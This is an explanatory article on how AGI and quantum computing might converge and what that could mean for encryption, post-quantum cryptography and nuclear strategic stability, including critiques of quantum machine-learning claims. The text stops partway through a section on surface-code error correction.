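# AGI and quantum computing: how their convergence could affect encryption, deterrence and strategic stability

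## What AGI, quantum computing and strategic stability are, and the ways they could meet

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of objects such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A large enough one could break much of the encryption that governments, banks and ordinary internet users rely on. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals deter each other and neither gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The three subjects meet because nuclear-armed states protect their messages with encryption, hide part of their forces, and worry about any technology that might let a rival read the messages or find the forces.

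There is no agreed definition of AGI. Some definitions cover every mental task a person can do, while others cover only paid work. Some require the ability of an average adult, and others that of the best expert in each field. People also disagree about whether a single system must do it all. A date for AGI therefore means little unless the definition is given.

### Qubits, interference and measurement

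An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of them 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 with weights called amplitudes. The square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of reading that value, so two amplitudes of 1/√2 give even odds. Measurement returns a single 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, compares the qubit to a coin spinning in the air. The comparison fits measurement, but it leaves out cancellation, which makes quantum computers useful. Amplitudes can cancel each other because they can be negative, while a spinning coin has only probabilities, which are never negative.

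Physicists call this interference, and a single qubit is enough to show it. The operation that Grover (1996) calls a "fair coin flip" in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* turns 0 into (0 + 1)/√2 and 1 into (0 − 1)/√2, so from either start a measurement gives 0 half the time. If the qubit is already in the mixture (0 − 1)/√2 when the operation is applied, the two routes to 0 contribute +1/2 and −1/2 and cancel. The two routes to 1 contribute +1/2 each, so the measurement always gives 1. If the qubit starts in (0 + 1)/√2, which has the same odds and differs only in a sign, the measurement always gives 0.

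With n qubits there are 2^n amplitudes. An ordinary computer needs about 16 gigabytes of memory to hold them for 30 qubits and more than 16 petabytes for 50, by Krelina's count. A measurement returns only one of the 2^n possibilities, and without further work it is a random one, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and return the right one. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that wrong answers cancel and right ones add up. A large speed-up also requires the problem to have some regularity to exploit, and few problems have one that anybody knows how to use. Krelina lists the shortage of such algorithms among the field's main obstacles, and expects quantum processors to work as accelerators for particular tasks alongside ordinary computers.

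Noise is another obstacle because it causes errors in physical qubits, the individual hardware units. Engineers combine many physical qubits into a logical qubit, a reliable unit whose errors the machine can detect and correct. Each logical qubit can require hundreds of physical qubits or more. Nobody has yet built a code-breaking quantum computer (officials say "cryptographically relevant"), meaning one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption in use today.

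### Public-key and symmetric encryption

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. The usual method is AES, whose longest keys have 256 bits. It is fast, but the two sides must already share the key, which is hard to arrange between strangers. Public-key encryption solves that problem with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Digital signatures use a similar pair. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one.

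Most secure connections use both public-key and symmetric cryptography. A browser and a website first use a public-key method to agree on a new symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the traffic with AES or a similar cipher. An attacker who breaks the first step gets the symmetric key and can read the traffic without breaking AES.

In RSA, one of the two common public-key methods, the published key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but as far as anyone knows, ordinary computers cannot feasibly recover them from N at the key lengths now recommended. Elliptic-curve encryption, the other common method, relies on the difficulty of a version of the discrete logarithm problem, in which the attacker knows the result of repeating an operation and must work out the number of repetitions.

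### Shor's algorithm and Grover's search

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, makes both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography vulnerable. It factors a number indirectly, by finding the period of a repeating sequence, as in the example of factoring 15.

One way to factor 15 starts with a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing the successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat. The period is 4, so 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15. It equals (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides this product but divides neither 48 nor 50, each of those numbers must share a factor with 15. The factors are therefore 3, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 15, and 5, the greatest common divisor of 50 and 15.

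Some choices fail because the period is odd or because the second bracket is itself a multiple of 15, as with 14. Shor proves in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that for a product of two different odd primes, a random choice works at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

An ordinary computer does all of this quickly except for finding the period. For 15 anyone can do it on paper. For an RSA number of 2,048 bits, the period can itself have hundreds of digits, and no computer could follow the sequence until it repeats. This is the only step that needs quantum hardware:

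1. The machine puts one group of qubits into an equal mixture of all exponents from 0 to 255. (The rule is to take a power of two between N² and 2N², here 256.)
2. It computes the matching remainder of 7^x in a second group of qubits. Exponents with the same remainder now lie exactly 4 apart.
3. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform makes the amplitudes add up at multiples of 256/4, which is 64, and cancel everywhere else.
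4. A measurement gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, with equal odds. A reading of 192 gives 192/256 = 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A reading of 64 works too. The other two give too small a denominator, and the operator runs the machine again.

The measurement reveals only the spacing, not the whole sequence, but that is enough for factoring. Periods rarely divide the power of two evenly. In Shor's example, which factors 33 using a sequence with period 10, the readings cluster near multiples of 25.6, and a standard rounding method recovers the right fraction.

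Shor's algorithm factors large numbers in far fewer steps than the number field sieve, the best ordinary method in the comparison. Its step count grows only a little faster than the square of the number of digits, while the sieve's grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. This is a mathematical result about a machine that did not exist when Shor published it. *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance* describes a later, small demonstration that used seven atomic nuclei in a molecule as qubits and factored 15 into 3 and 5. *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution*, which covers runs with both 7 and 11 as the starting number, acknowledges that there is no real need to run the quantum algorithm for 15. Such runs are evidence of control over qubits, but they provide little evidence of how soon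 anyone could factor an RSA key.

AES has no known period of this kind, so an attacker has to guess the key, and a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values. Grover's search speeds up any kind of guessing, though by much less than period-finding speeds up the attacks that can use it. With M candidates, the machine starts with the same small amplitude, 1/√M, on each, and then repeats two operations. It flips the sign of the amplitude on the candidate that passes a test for the right key, and then reflects every amplitude about the average. Each round raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/√M and hardly changes the others. After roughly √M rounds, a measurement will probably return the right key.

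The square root of 2^256 is 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine running a billion billion rounds a second would still need about ten trillion years. Grover cites a proof that no quantum method can search an unstructured list of M items in fewer than about √M steps, so a cleverer search could not do much better. A faster attack on AES would have to exploit a weakness in AES itself. This is why quantum computers are usually judged a grave threat to public-key encryption but a modest one to symmetric encryption, which users can strengthen with longer keys.

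Quantum-resistant encryption, or post-quantum cryptography, replaces factoring and discrete logarithms with problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. The leading candidates use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on a flat sheet, but nobody knows a practical way to do it in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical scheme, the public key is in effect a problem of this kind and the private key is its solution. A structured lattice has extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption more efficient but may help attackers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes this trade-off and says that the main US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use structured lattices. ML-KEM is already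 widely used, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, names Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support it. As with factoring, nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, so confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks.

### Strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence between rivals depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide most of this capability because an attacker cannot easily find them all.

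The term "strategic stability" is common but loosely defined. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses that the US arms-control official Edward Warner distinguished. In the narrowest, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful relations in general. American officials mostly keep to the narrow sense, Russian usage varies, and some Chinese writers doubt that the concept fits two countries of unequal strength. The narrow sense is the most useful for judging a technology, since one can ask whether a new sensor or code-breaking machine changes any state's incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) also takes the narrow sense as a baseline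 and ties it closely to a joint statement that Washington and Moscow made in June 1990. In that statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the two governments promised to favour forces that could survive an attack. They also named "unexpected technological breakthrough" as a possible cause of nuclear war, along with accident, miscalculation and terrorism.

The narrow sense has two parts. **Crisis stability** means that neither side gains from striking first. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described the danger as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If each side's weapons could destroy the other's, each may fire only because it fears that the other is about to. Acton thinks a state with this fear is much more likely to launch a limited nuclear attack, meant to frighten the opponent into backing down, than an all-out strike. States have also raised their alert levels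 out of the same fear, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent.

**Arms-race stability** means that neither side gains from racing to build more weapons. Before 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was content with a small long-range force. He then learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike, and Acton lists the resulting fear as one reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

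Acton treats these as one phenomenon on two timescales. In his view, stability holds as long as neither side has, or "perceives", a reason to alter its forces out of fear that its rival will use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Perception matters because a state that merely believes its submarines can be detected, or its orders read, may act as if they can.

Critics object that wars begin over politics and that the technical state of the arsenals is rarely decisive. Acton accepts the first point but answers that, once relations have broken down, it still matters whether fear alone can drive a leader to war. New technology can strengthen or weaken stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns of non-nuclear weapons and AI-aided surveillance that might cripple a retaliatory force, but also notes that better cybersecurity and analysis could help leaders keep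 control in a crisis.

### Four claims of convergence

Wenting He's *Entangled Frontiers* (2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines quantum–AI convergence as a "mutually reinforcing relationship" in which progress in one field speeds up the other, and in which the two together could produce capabilities "that neither could achieve alone". The definition covers AI in general, not AGI in particular, includes quantum sensors and communications as well as computers, and specifies no dates. Much discussion of convergence adds a shared arrival date and a shared threat to encryption, so it combines four claims that can be true or false separately.

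*AI helps build quantum computers.* Laboratories can test this directly by running the same hardware with and without machine learning. Wenting He sees the most promise in error correction and also mentions qubit design and device control. Early experiments are encouraging, but most of these uses still need further engineering advances. Even a clear success in one component would not show how much sooner a complete machine would arrive.

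*Quantum computers improve AI.* Showing this would require a quantum model to beat the best ordinary methods on a task that matters, and Wenting He reports that none has yet done so in real-world use. Modern AI learns from terabytes of data, which are slow to move in and out of quantum memory, so any gains are more likely on small datasets and a few computationally heavy problems. A machine-learning program that corrects qubit errors very well is not evidence that quantum computers improve AI, although people sometimes cite it as such.

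*Both threaten the same encryption.* The mathematics for breaking RSA and elliptic curves with a quantum computer is complete, but the necessary hardware does not yet exist. AI can threaten encryption by discovering new mathematics, which may break any scheme, including quantum-resistant ones, and nobody can predict when that will happen. This does not require AGI. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used unreleased versions of its Claude models to find a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant standards. The attack would need a quantum computer, so it is a rare case in which the two technologies would be dangerous only in combination. According to CIRG, at the key sizes in use, it requires far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

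*AGI and quantum computing could arrive within a few years of each other.* The evidence for this is forecasts, each of which defines the technology it predicts in its own way. The timing could coincide by chance, without either field helping the other. The two could also arrive further apart even if AI speeds up quantum engineering, because the remaining hardware work might still be slow.

Each claim needs its own evidence and has different implications for strategic stability. A code-breaking quantum computer could expose a rival's messages even if it never trained a better AI model. Belief in convergence may also lead states that fear falling behind to start racing before there is good evidence for it. Wenting He judges that quantum–AI military scenarios, though most are speculative, are already plausible enough to drive competition among military powers.

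## The Quantum AI proposal: would quantum computers make AI more capable?

In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time the field turns one hundred, in the 2050s. Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory. Their essay appeared in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. They define Quantum AI as AI "with access to quantum computational resources". This definition covers both a neural network that runs on qubits and an ordinary chatbot that uses a quantum computer as a tool, for example by sending it a chemistry problem and reading the answer.

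The essay gives several reasons to expect quantum computers to improve AI. They could simulate molecules and materials, producing training data unavailable by other means. They could process quantum states directly and learn from exponentially fewer examples. They could find better solutions to optimisation problems, and might one day cut the cost of training large networks. Spiropulu and Neven also argue that some tasks, such as factoring, are out of reach for AI without quantum hardware.

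### Factoring as a limit on ordinary AI

A neural network could in principle learn to factor by training on many large numbers together with their prime factors. Spiropulu and Neven expect this to fail on ordinary hardware because the training and computing needed would grow exponentially with the length of the number. Their evidence is that about fifty years of searching have produced no efficient factoring method for ordinary computers. They estimate that a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a supercomputer and hours on a code-breaking quantum computer. ("Exponentially" is a little too strong, since the running time of the number field sieve grows more slowly than that.)

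Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers efficiently. In *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments*, a post on Google's research blog, McClean and Huang (2022) note that claims of exponential speed-ups over ordinary computers generally lack this kind of proof and so come "with an asterisk".

The argument also assumes that an AI would have to learn factoring from examples. An AI that can do mathematics might instead look for a new algorithm, and AI systems now settle questions that specialists had left open. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main theorem of *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* by Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), a JPMorganChase paper on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and Anthropic's models found the lattice attack described earlier. These results don't show that a fast factoring algorithm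 for ordinary computers exists, but they make the human failure to find one in fifty years weaker evidence that none does.

Whether quantum computers would make AI more capable matters little for AGI. People cannot factor 2,048-bit numbers, so a machine could match them at nearly all intellectual work without being able to factor them either. If quantum computers eventually can, an AI running on ordinary computers could send one the number and read back the factors.

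### Training data from simulated molecules

Chemists already train neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, using data from quantum-mechanical calculations on ordinary computers. The networks can be no more accurate than those calculations. The calculations are hardest when electrons are strongly correlated, meaning that the behaviour of one electron cannot be calculated separately from the others. The computation needed for an exact answer then grows exponentially with the number of electrons. A quantum computer avoids this because its qubits follow the same laws as the electrons.

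One of the essay's examples is protein structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes well, but it learned from the Protein Data Bank, which took fifty years to assemble. Data are scarcer for proteins attached to a membrane or to another molecule, partly because magnetic resonance, a main tool for measuring structure, often fails on them. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that a quantum simulation of nuclear spins can reveal the geometry of small organic molecules, and Spiropulu and Neven hope to scale the method up to proteins. Another example is fusion research, where engineers need to know how strongly a hot, dense plasma slows a fast alpha particle. Experiments under those conditions last less than about a billionth of a second, and the essay estimates that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

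The physics behind this argument is sound, and few people dispute that quantum computers should be good at simulating quantum systems. It is unclear how much data they will produce, how soon, and for which problems. Spiropulu and Neven accept that ordinary methods can sometimes give a good description of a molecule in its lowest energy state, and see the greatest need for quantum computers in modelling how quantum systems change over time. Wenting He regards some of these uses as largely hypothetical while the hardware is still experimental.

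The quantum computer would output the data as ordinary numbers, which would then be used to train an ordinary neural network. The essay compares the quantum computer to a laboratory that researchers can program. It could make AI much better at chemistry without changing the hardware the AI runs on.

### Learning from quantum states: the 2022 experiment

The claim about exponentially fewer examples rests on *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* by Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021), which *Science* published in 2022. The "examples" are copies of an unknown quantum state. In a conventional experiment, a physicist measures each copy as it arrives, which destroys it, and analyses the results on an ordinary computer. The team instead kept one copy in quantum memory until the next arrived, then measured the two together.

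In the main test, each copy had n qubits and contained one hidden pattern. Measuring a qubit along one of three directions, X, Y or Z, gives +1 or −1. The pattern was a list that gave each qubit a direction or left it out. Measuring a copy according to the list and multiplying the results would give the same sign 97.5% of the time. With any other list, the product was equally likely to be +1 or −1. After all the measurements, the team announced the real list and a decoy, and the task was to identify the real one.

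This is very hard when measuring one copy at a time, because the physicist has to choose directions before knowing the list, and there are 4^n possible lists. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed grows roughly as 2^n, however cleverly the physicist chooses. Measuring two copies together removes the need to choose. A procedure called a Bell measurement compares each qubit with its counterpart in the other copy and shows whether the pair agrees along each of X, Y and Z at once. It does not give the individual results, but the agreements and disagreements multiply to +1 about 95% of the time under the real list and only half the time under the decoy. On a perfect machine, a fixed number of copies is therefore enough for any n.

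Google's Sycamore processor misread each qubit 3% to 7% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, all 40 qubits are read correctly in only about one run in eight. The team therefore trained a neural network to interpret the noisy readings, using simulated data for systems of fewer than 8 qubits. They then applied it to real data for systems of 8 to 20 qubits, with two copies occupying up to 40 qubits. McClean and Huang report that at 20 qubits the two-copy method reached 70% accuracy with 10,000 times fewer measurements than a conventional approach. The conventional figure must have been calculated rather than measured, because from 10 qubits upwards the conventional runs failed to reach 70% even with 5,000 experiments.

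In a second test, the team tried to determine whether an unknown process would look the same if time ran backwards. With data from 500 two-copy runs per process, a standard statistical method separated the symmetrical processes from the others without labelled examples. Data from 1,000 conventional runs per process showed no visible separation. The circuits in these experiments contained up to 1,300 gates.

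Unlike the factoring claim, this advantage has a complete proof. A faster ordinary computer could not close the gap, because conventional measurements do not collect the necessary information. But the advantage applies more narrowly than the phrase "exponentially fewer training examples" suggests. The team prepared the "unknown" states inside the processor, and McClean and Huang call the set-up "contrived". A practical version would need sensors that can pass quantum states to a quantum computer intact. The theorem also does not apply to text, images or computer code, which make up most of a language model's training data. Anyone can copy such data and read them again, so the learner does not have to choose one measurement and destroy the example.

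### Optimisation and the quadratic speed-up

Many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes or designing a chip, require finding the best of an enormous number of combinations. Spiropulu and Neven write that for many classes of such problems, a quantum computer can reach the same quality of solution in quadratically fewer steps, the same gain as in Grover's search, where N steps become about √N. But each quantum step is slow, mostly because of error correction.

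Suppose that an ordinary step takes t_c = 1 nanosecond and a quantum step takes t_q = 1 millisecond. The quantum computer finishes first if

√N × t_q < N × t_c.

Dividing both sides by √N × t_c and squaring gives N > (t_q/t_c)². The ratio t_q/t_c is a million, so the quantum computer is faster only if the problem takes more than 10^12 ordinary steps. For a problem of exactly that size, the quantum computer performs a million steps of a millisecond each, which takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The ordinary computer takes just as long.

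The 17-minute break-even time assumes a single ordinary processor. Searches of this kind are easy to divide, and a million processors together complete a step every 10^-15 seconds on average. The ratio of quantum to classical step time then rises to 10^12, and N has to exceed 10^24. At that break-even point, the quantum computer performs 10^12 steps of a millisecond each, which takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A million quantum computers could also share the search and bring the break-even time back to 17 minutes, but each would have to be a large error-corrected machine.

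In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean, Neven and colleagues (2020) estimated how long a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would take to break even with ordinary processors, using estimates for superconducting hardware. Their most generous case assumed that a quantum step took 17 milliseconds and an ordinary step 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would then break even with one processor after 2.4 hours, and with 3,000 processors after about a year. In a more realistic case, an optimisation problem with 512 variables, it would take 320 days to break even with a single processor. They concluded that quadratic speed-ups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage unless error correction improved a great deal.

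Larger speed-ups change the result quickly. If the quantum computer needs M steps where the ordinary one needs M³ or M⁴, the formula in Babbush and colleagues gives these break-even times for the millisecond and nanosecond example:

| Ordinary steps for M quantum steps | Against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| M² (quadratic) | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| M³ (cubic) | 1 second | 17 minutes |
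| M⁴ (quartic) | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

The essay's case for better optimisation therefore depends on finding more than quadratic speed-ups for useful problems. Its main example is decoded quantum interferometry, a recent algorithm for a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. In this problem, each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) calls the method a "candidate" for quantum advantage, because it beats the best known ordinary method but nobody has ruled out a better ordinary one. Wu and Yang (2026) prove an advantage in memory in *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting*. They show that on a generalised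 version of the problem, the quantum method can satisfy 93% of the constraints with very little memory and a single pass through the data, while an ordinary algorithm needs far more memory to satisfy even 76%, however long it runs.

Polynomials have a lot of regularity that an algorithm can exploit, and it is unclear how many problems in logistics or engineering have similar regularity. According to the essay's own table of quantum methods, speed-ups beyond quadratic are established "only for very specific optimization problems".

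### The cost of loading classical data

A quantum computer that trained modern AI systems would have to take in their enormous data sets. Only a small number of bits can go in or out at a time, as Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge, so the 2^n amplitudes of n qubits can't serve as a vast store of data.

They propose getting around this bottleneck with quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. They cite an algorithm, co-written by Neven, that could train certain wide and deep neural networks on data stored in QRAM. They estimate that ordinary training on n examples takes about t × n² steps, where t is the number of passes through the data and the network has about as many weights as there are examples. The quantum method would take about n + t × log(n). For a trillion examples and a hundred passes, that is 10^26 steps for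 ordinary training and roughly 10^12 for the quantum method. Nearly all of the quantum steps load the data, so training another network on the same data would add very few.

Nobody knows how to build a large, error-corrected QRAM at an acceptable cost, as the essay acknowledges. A QRAM may also need so much ordinary hardware to control it that there is little point in building one. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves.

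### Tang's classical imitations

Even a QRAM with no overhead would not guarantee an exponential speed-up. In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers, using a table of customers and products in which people's tastes fall into a small number of types. Its running time grew with the logarithm of the table's size, while the running time of every known algorithm for ordinary computers grew in proportion to the size itself. It was among the best candidates for an exponential quantum speed-up in machine learning until July 2018, when Ewin Tang published an algorithm for ordinary computers whose running time also grew only with the logarithm. These dates are from *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024).

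*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) shows that an ordinary computer can exploit the way the quantum algorithm stores its data. To prepare a quantum state quickly, the quantum algorithm keeps a tree of subtotals of the squared entries. If a customer rates two products 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, and their total is 25. The quantum computer uses the tree to prepare a state with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5, and measuring that state returns the first product 36% of the time and the second 64%. An ordinary computer can use the same tree to pick products at random with the same odds. It never has to read the whole table, because the tree leads it to the large entries.

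Tang's algorithm uses this sampling to pick a small set of rows, works out the main types of taste from them, and then draws a recommendation. Others extended the idea, known as dequantisation, to linear equations, regression and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Tang's first version was impractical because its running time grew roughly as the twelfth power of the number of taste types, though Tang suspected that better techniques would bring this down. The algorithm still showed that much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from comparing a quantum computer that had well-organised data with an ordinary computer that did not.

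The imitation fails for unknown quantum states like those in the 2022 experiment. Huang and colleagues point out that filling such a tree with the entries of a quantum state would take exponentially many measurements.

Later work made the imitations more efficient, and by 2026 the remaining question was how close they could come to matching the quantum algorithms. Chakrabarti and colleagues answered it for several tasks in linear algebra. The number of look-ups needed depends on a quantity ρ, whose square roughly measures how many independent patterns account for most of the data table. Quantum algorithms need about ρ look-ups, while the best ordinary ones need about ρ⁴. With ρ = 100, that is about a hundred look-ups against a hundred million. The theorem that GPT-6.1 Sol found proves that no ordinary algorithm can do much better in the worst case. This is the quartic speed-up that looks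 promising in the table above.

The proof excludes the steps needed to build the stored data for both the quantum and the ordinary computer. In the hard cases the table has about ρ⁴ entries, so the ordinary computer can do about as well by reading the whole table. Loading it into a QRAM would also take about ρ⁴ steps. The quantum computer therefore gains little on a single problem and would have to reuse the loaded data many times to be faster overall.

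### The 2026 claim of advantage on large data sets

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues, including Neven, proposed a way to avoid QRAM. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, processes each piece of data as it arrives and then discards it. Suppose there are N items and some of them are marked. Each time a marked item turns up, the machine rotates that item's amplitude by a small angle of πN/M, where M is the total number of samples. Each item turns up about M/N times, so a marked item's rotations add up to π, or half a turn, which flips the sign of its amplitude. Grover's search and many other quantum algorithms start from this sign flip.

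The drawback is the number of samples needed, which is about N × Q² for an algorithm that uses the sign flip Q times. Grover's search uses it about √N times, so it would need about N² samples, which would eliminate any benefit. The method therefore helps only where the quantum advantage is more than quadratic. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues prove that a very small quantum computer can classify data, reduce their dimensions and solve linear equations. An ordinary computer that sees the same number of samples cannot do this with a memory of N^0.99 or less. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

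They also estimated the memory savings on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, the quantum method needed 10,000 to a million times less memory than the ordinary methods. These figures come from simulations on ordinary computers and from the method's mathematical guarantees, not from a quantum processor. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, or about half a gigabyte, which is less than a phone's memory.

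The method therefore saves memory but not necessarily time. Zhao and colleagues concede that an ordinary computer with enough memory for the whole data set "may be faster in practice". They see more promise in data streams too large to store, such as those from particle colliders and sky surveys. They compared their method only with general-purpose algorithms and left those tuned to a particular data set for later work.

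Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what running the method would require. The qubits have to hold their state for as long as data keep arriving, and the control system has to feed in each new sample during the calculation. Most current quantum platforms only accept a finished program and return a result. Markidis therefore prepared the circuits in advance and tested them on matching DNA sequences. The method found good matches with relatively few samples, but the circuits were too long for any current device. Preparing them in advance also loses the proven memory advantage, because an ordinary computer then has to build and store the circuits.

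### Barren plateaus

Another approach is to make the neural network itself quantum. Researchers build a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable settings, run it, and measure how far the output is from the desired one. An ordinary computer then works out which way to change each setting to reduce the error. Ordinary neural networks learn the same way, and the method works only if a small change in a setting makes a measurable difference.

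In large quantum circuits, the error is often almost the same for nearly every choice of settings. Researchers call this a barren plateau. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. The error depends on the overlap between two objects in a space whose dimensions multiply with every added qubit, and two objects that point in unrelated directions in such a space hardly overlap.

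Suppose the variance of the training signal halves with each added qubit. At 50 qubits a typical signal is about 2^-25, or one part in 30 million. The random error of a measurement shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the signal takes about 2^50 runs. At a million runs a second, one adjustment to one setting would take about 36 years.

Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but they tend to be easy to simulate on an ordinary computer. Cerezo and colleagues examined the commonly used designs one by one and found that each avoids the plateau by keeping the calculation within a small part of the full space. An ordinary computer can usually keep track of that part, sometimes after a quantum computer has supplied some initial measurements, so the circuit can learn but no longer needs to run on a quantum computer. They did not prove that this always happens. A good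 choice of starting settings might avoid the problem, and they constructed one artificial circuit that is trainable but not easy to simulate. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off and notes that such exceptions, some of which mimic Shor's algorithm, have no practical use in machine learning.

Xie, Szpankowski and Grama (2026), in *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable*, have since devised a test that estimates the strength of a circuit's training signal before a full training run. They argue that a trainable circuit need not be easy to simulate, but all of their trainable examples can be simulated, and they make "no claim of quantum advantage".

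Spiropulu and Neven respond to such doubts by noting that ordinary neural networks also succeeded through trial and error, long before anyone could explain why they worked so well. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages of quantum learning will matter in practice, and expect that finding out will require larger machines. That is reasonable, but trial and error requires circuits that can learn, and barren plateaus, which hinder learning, get worse as machines grow.

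### Whether AGI depends on quantum hardware

Wenting He, writing for UNIDIR, expects quantum machine learning to supplement ordinary methods rather than replace them. The possible gains include modelling complicated probability distributions and using fewer parameters to match an ordinary model's performance. For now, the practical option is a hybrid system that uses a quantum processor only for the hardest calculations. Wenting He thinks systems that keep data in quantum form from sensor to result are much further off.

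No known path to AGI depends on quantum hardware. The most capable AI systems run on ordinary chips, and GPT-6.1 Sol was running on such chips when it found a theorem about quantum algorithms that experts then struggled to follow. The proven advantages of quantum computers are in tasks such as identifying an unknown quantum state or classifying a stream of data too large to store. People cannot do these tasks unaided, so a machine could match human abilities without being able to do them.

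Spiropulu and Neven also argue more generally that, because physics determines which operations a computer can perform, the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. This may well be right about the distant limit of AI, but AGI requires only human-level performance, which could be far below that limit.

AI might need quantum hardware if human thought relied on quantum computation. The essay suggests that quantum processes may produce consciousness and free will, and mentions unpublished data in which isotopes of xenon differ in anaesthetic strength. Confirming these results would matter for the study of anaesthesia, and perhaps of consciousness. It would not show that reasoning, writing or planning needs qubits, and AI already does a good deal of all three without them.

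A more practical possibility is that ordinary hardware becomes too expensive before AGI arrives. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that training one large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours of energy, the output of a nuclear power plant over ten hours. If costs like these stopped progress, cheaper quantum training would be valuable, but the method they describe needs a large QRAM, which is an unsolved engineering problem. Quantum computers are more likely to contribute to AI first by supplying chemical data or performing a few specialised calculations, and an AGI could arrive before they are useful for either.

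## Machine-learning decoders: AI that helps quantum computers correct their errors

AI is already useful to quantum computers, mainly in correcting their errors. By Wenting He's figures, the best superconducting processors have error rates between 0.1% and 1% on two-qubit operations. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) write in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* that factoring a 2,048-bit number would require fewer than one error in ten billion logical operations. Error correction has to close most of that gap. Part of error correction is recognising patterns in noisy data, which neural networks do well.

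### From alarms to corrections

A logical qubit spreads one state over many physical qubits. The machine has to find errors in those qubits without measuring the state, because measuring it would destroy it. The simplest code uses three qubits, with 000 standing for 0 and 111 for 1. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has probably flipped. If both fail, the second qubit has probably flipped. The checks compare neighbours without revealing whether they are 0 or 1, so a superposition of 000 and 111 survives.

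This code misses errors that change the sign of an amplitude, which matter just as much in a quantum computer. The surface code, the usual choice for superconducting machines, catches both kinds. It arranges data qubits in a square grid with d on each side and places d² − 1 measuring qubits among them. Error correction then runs in a cycle:

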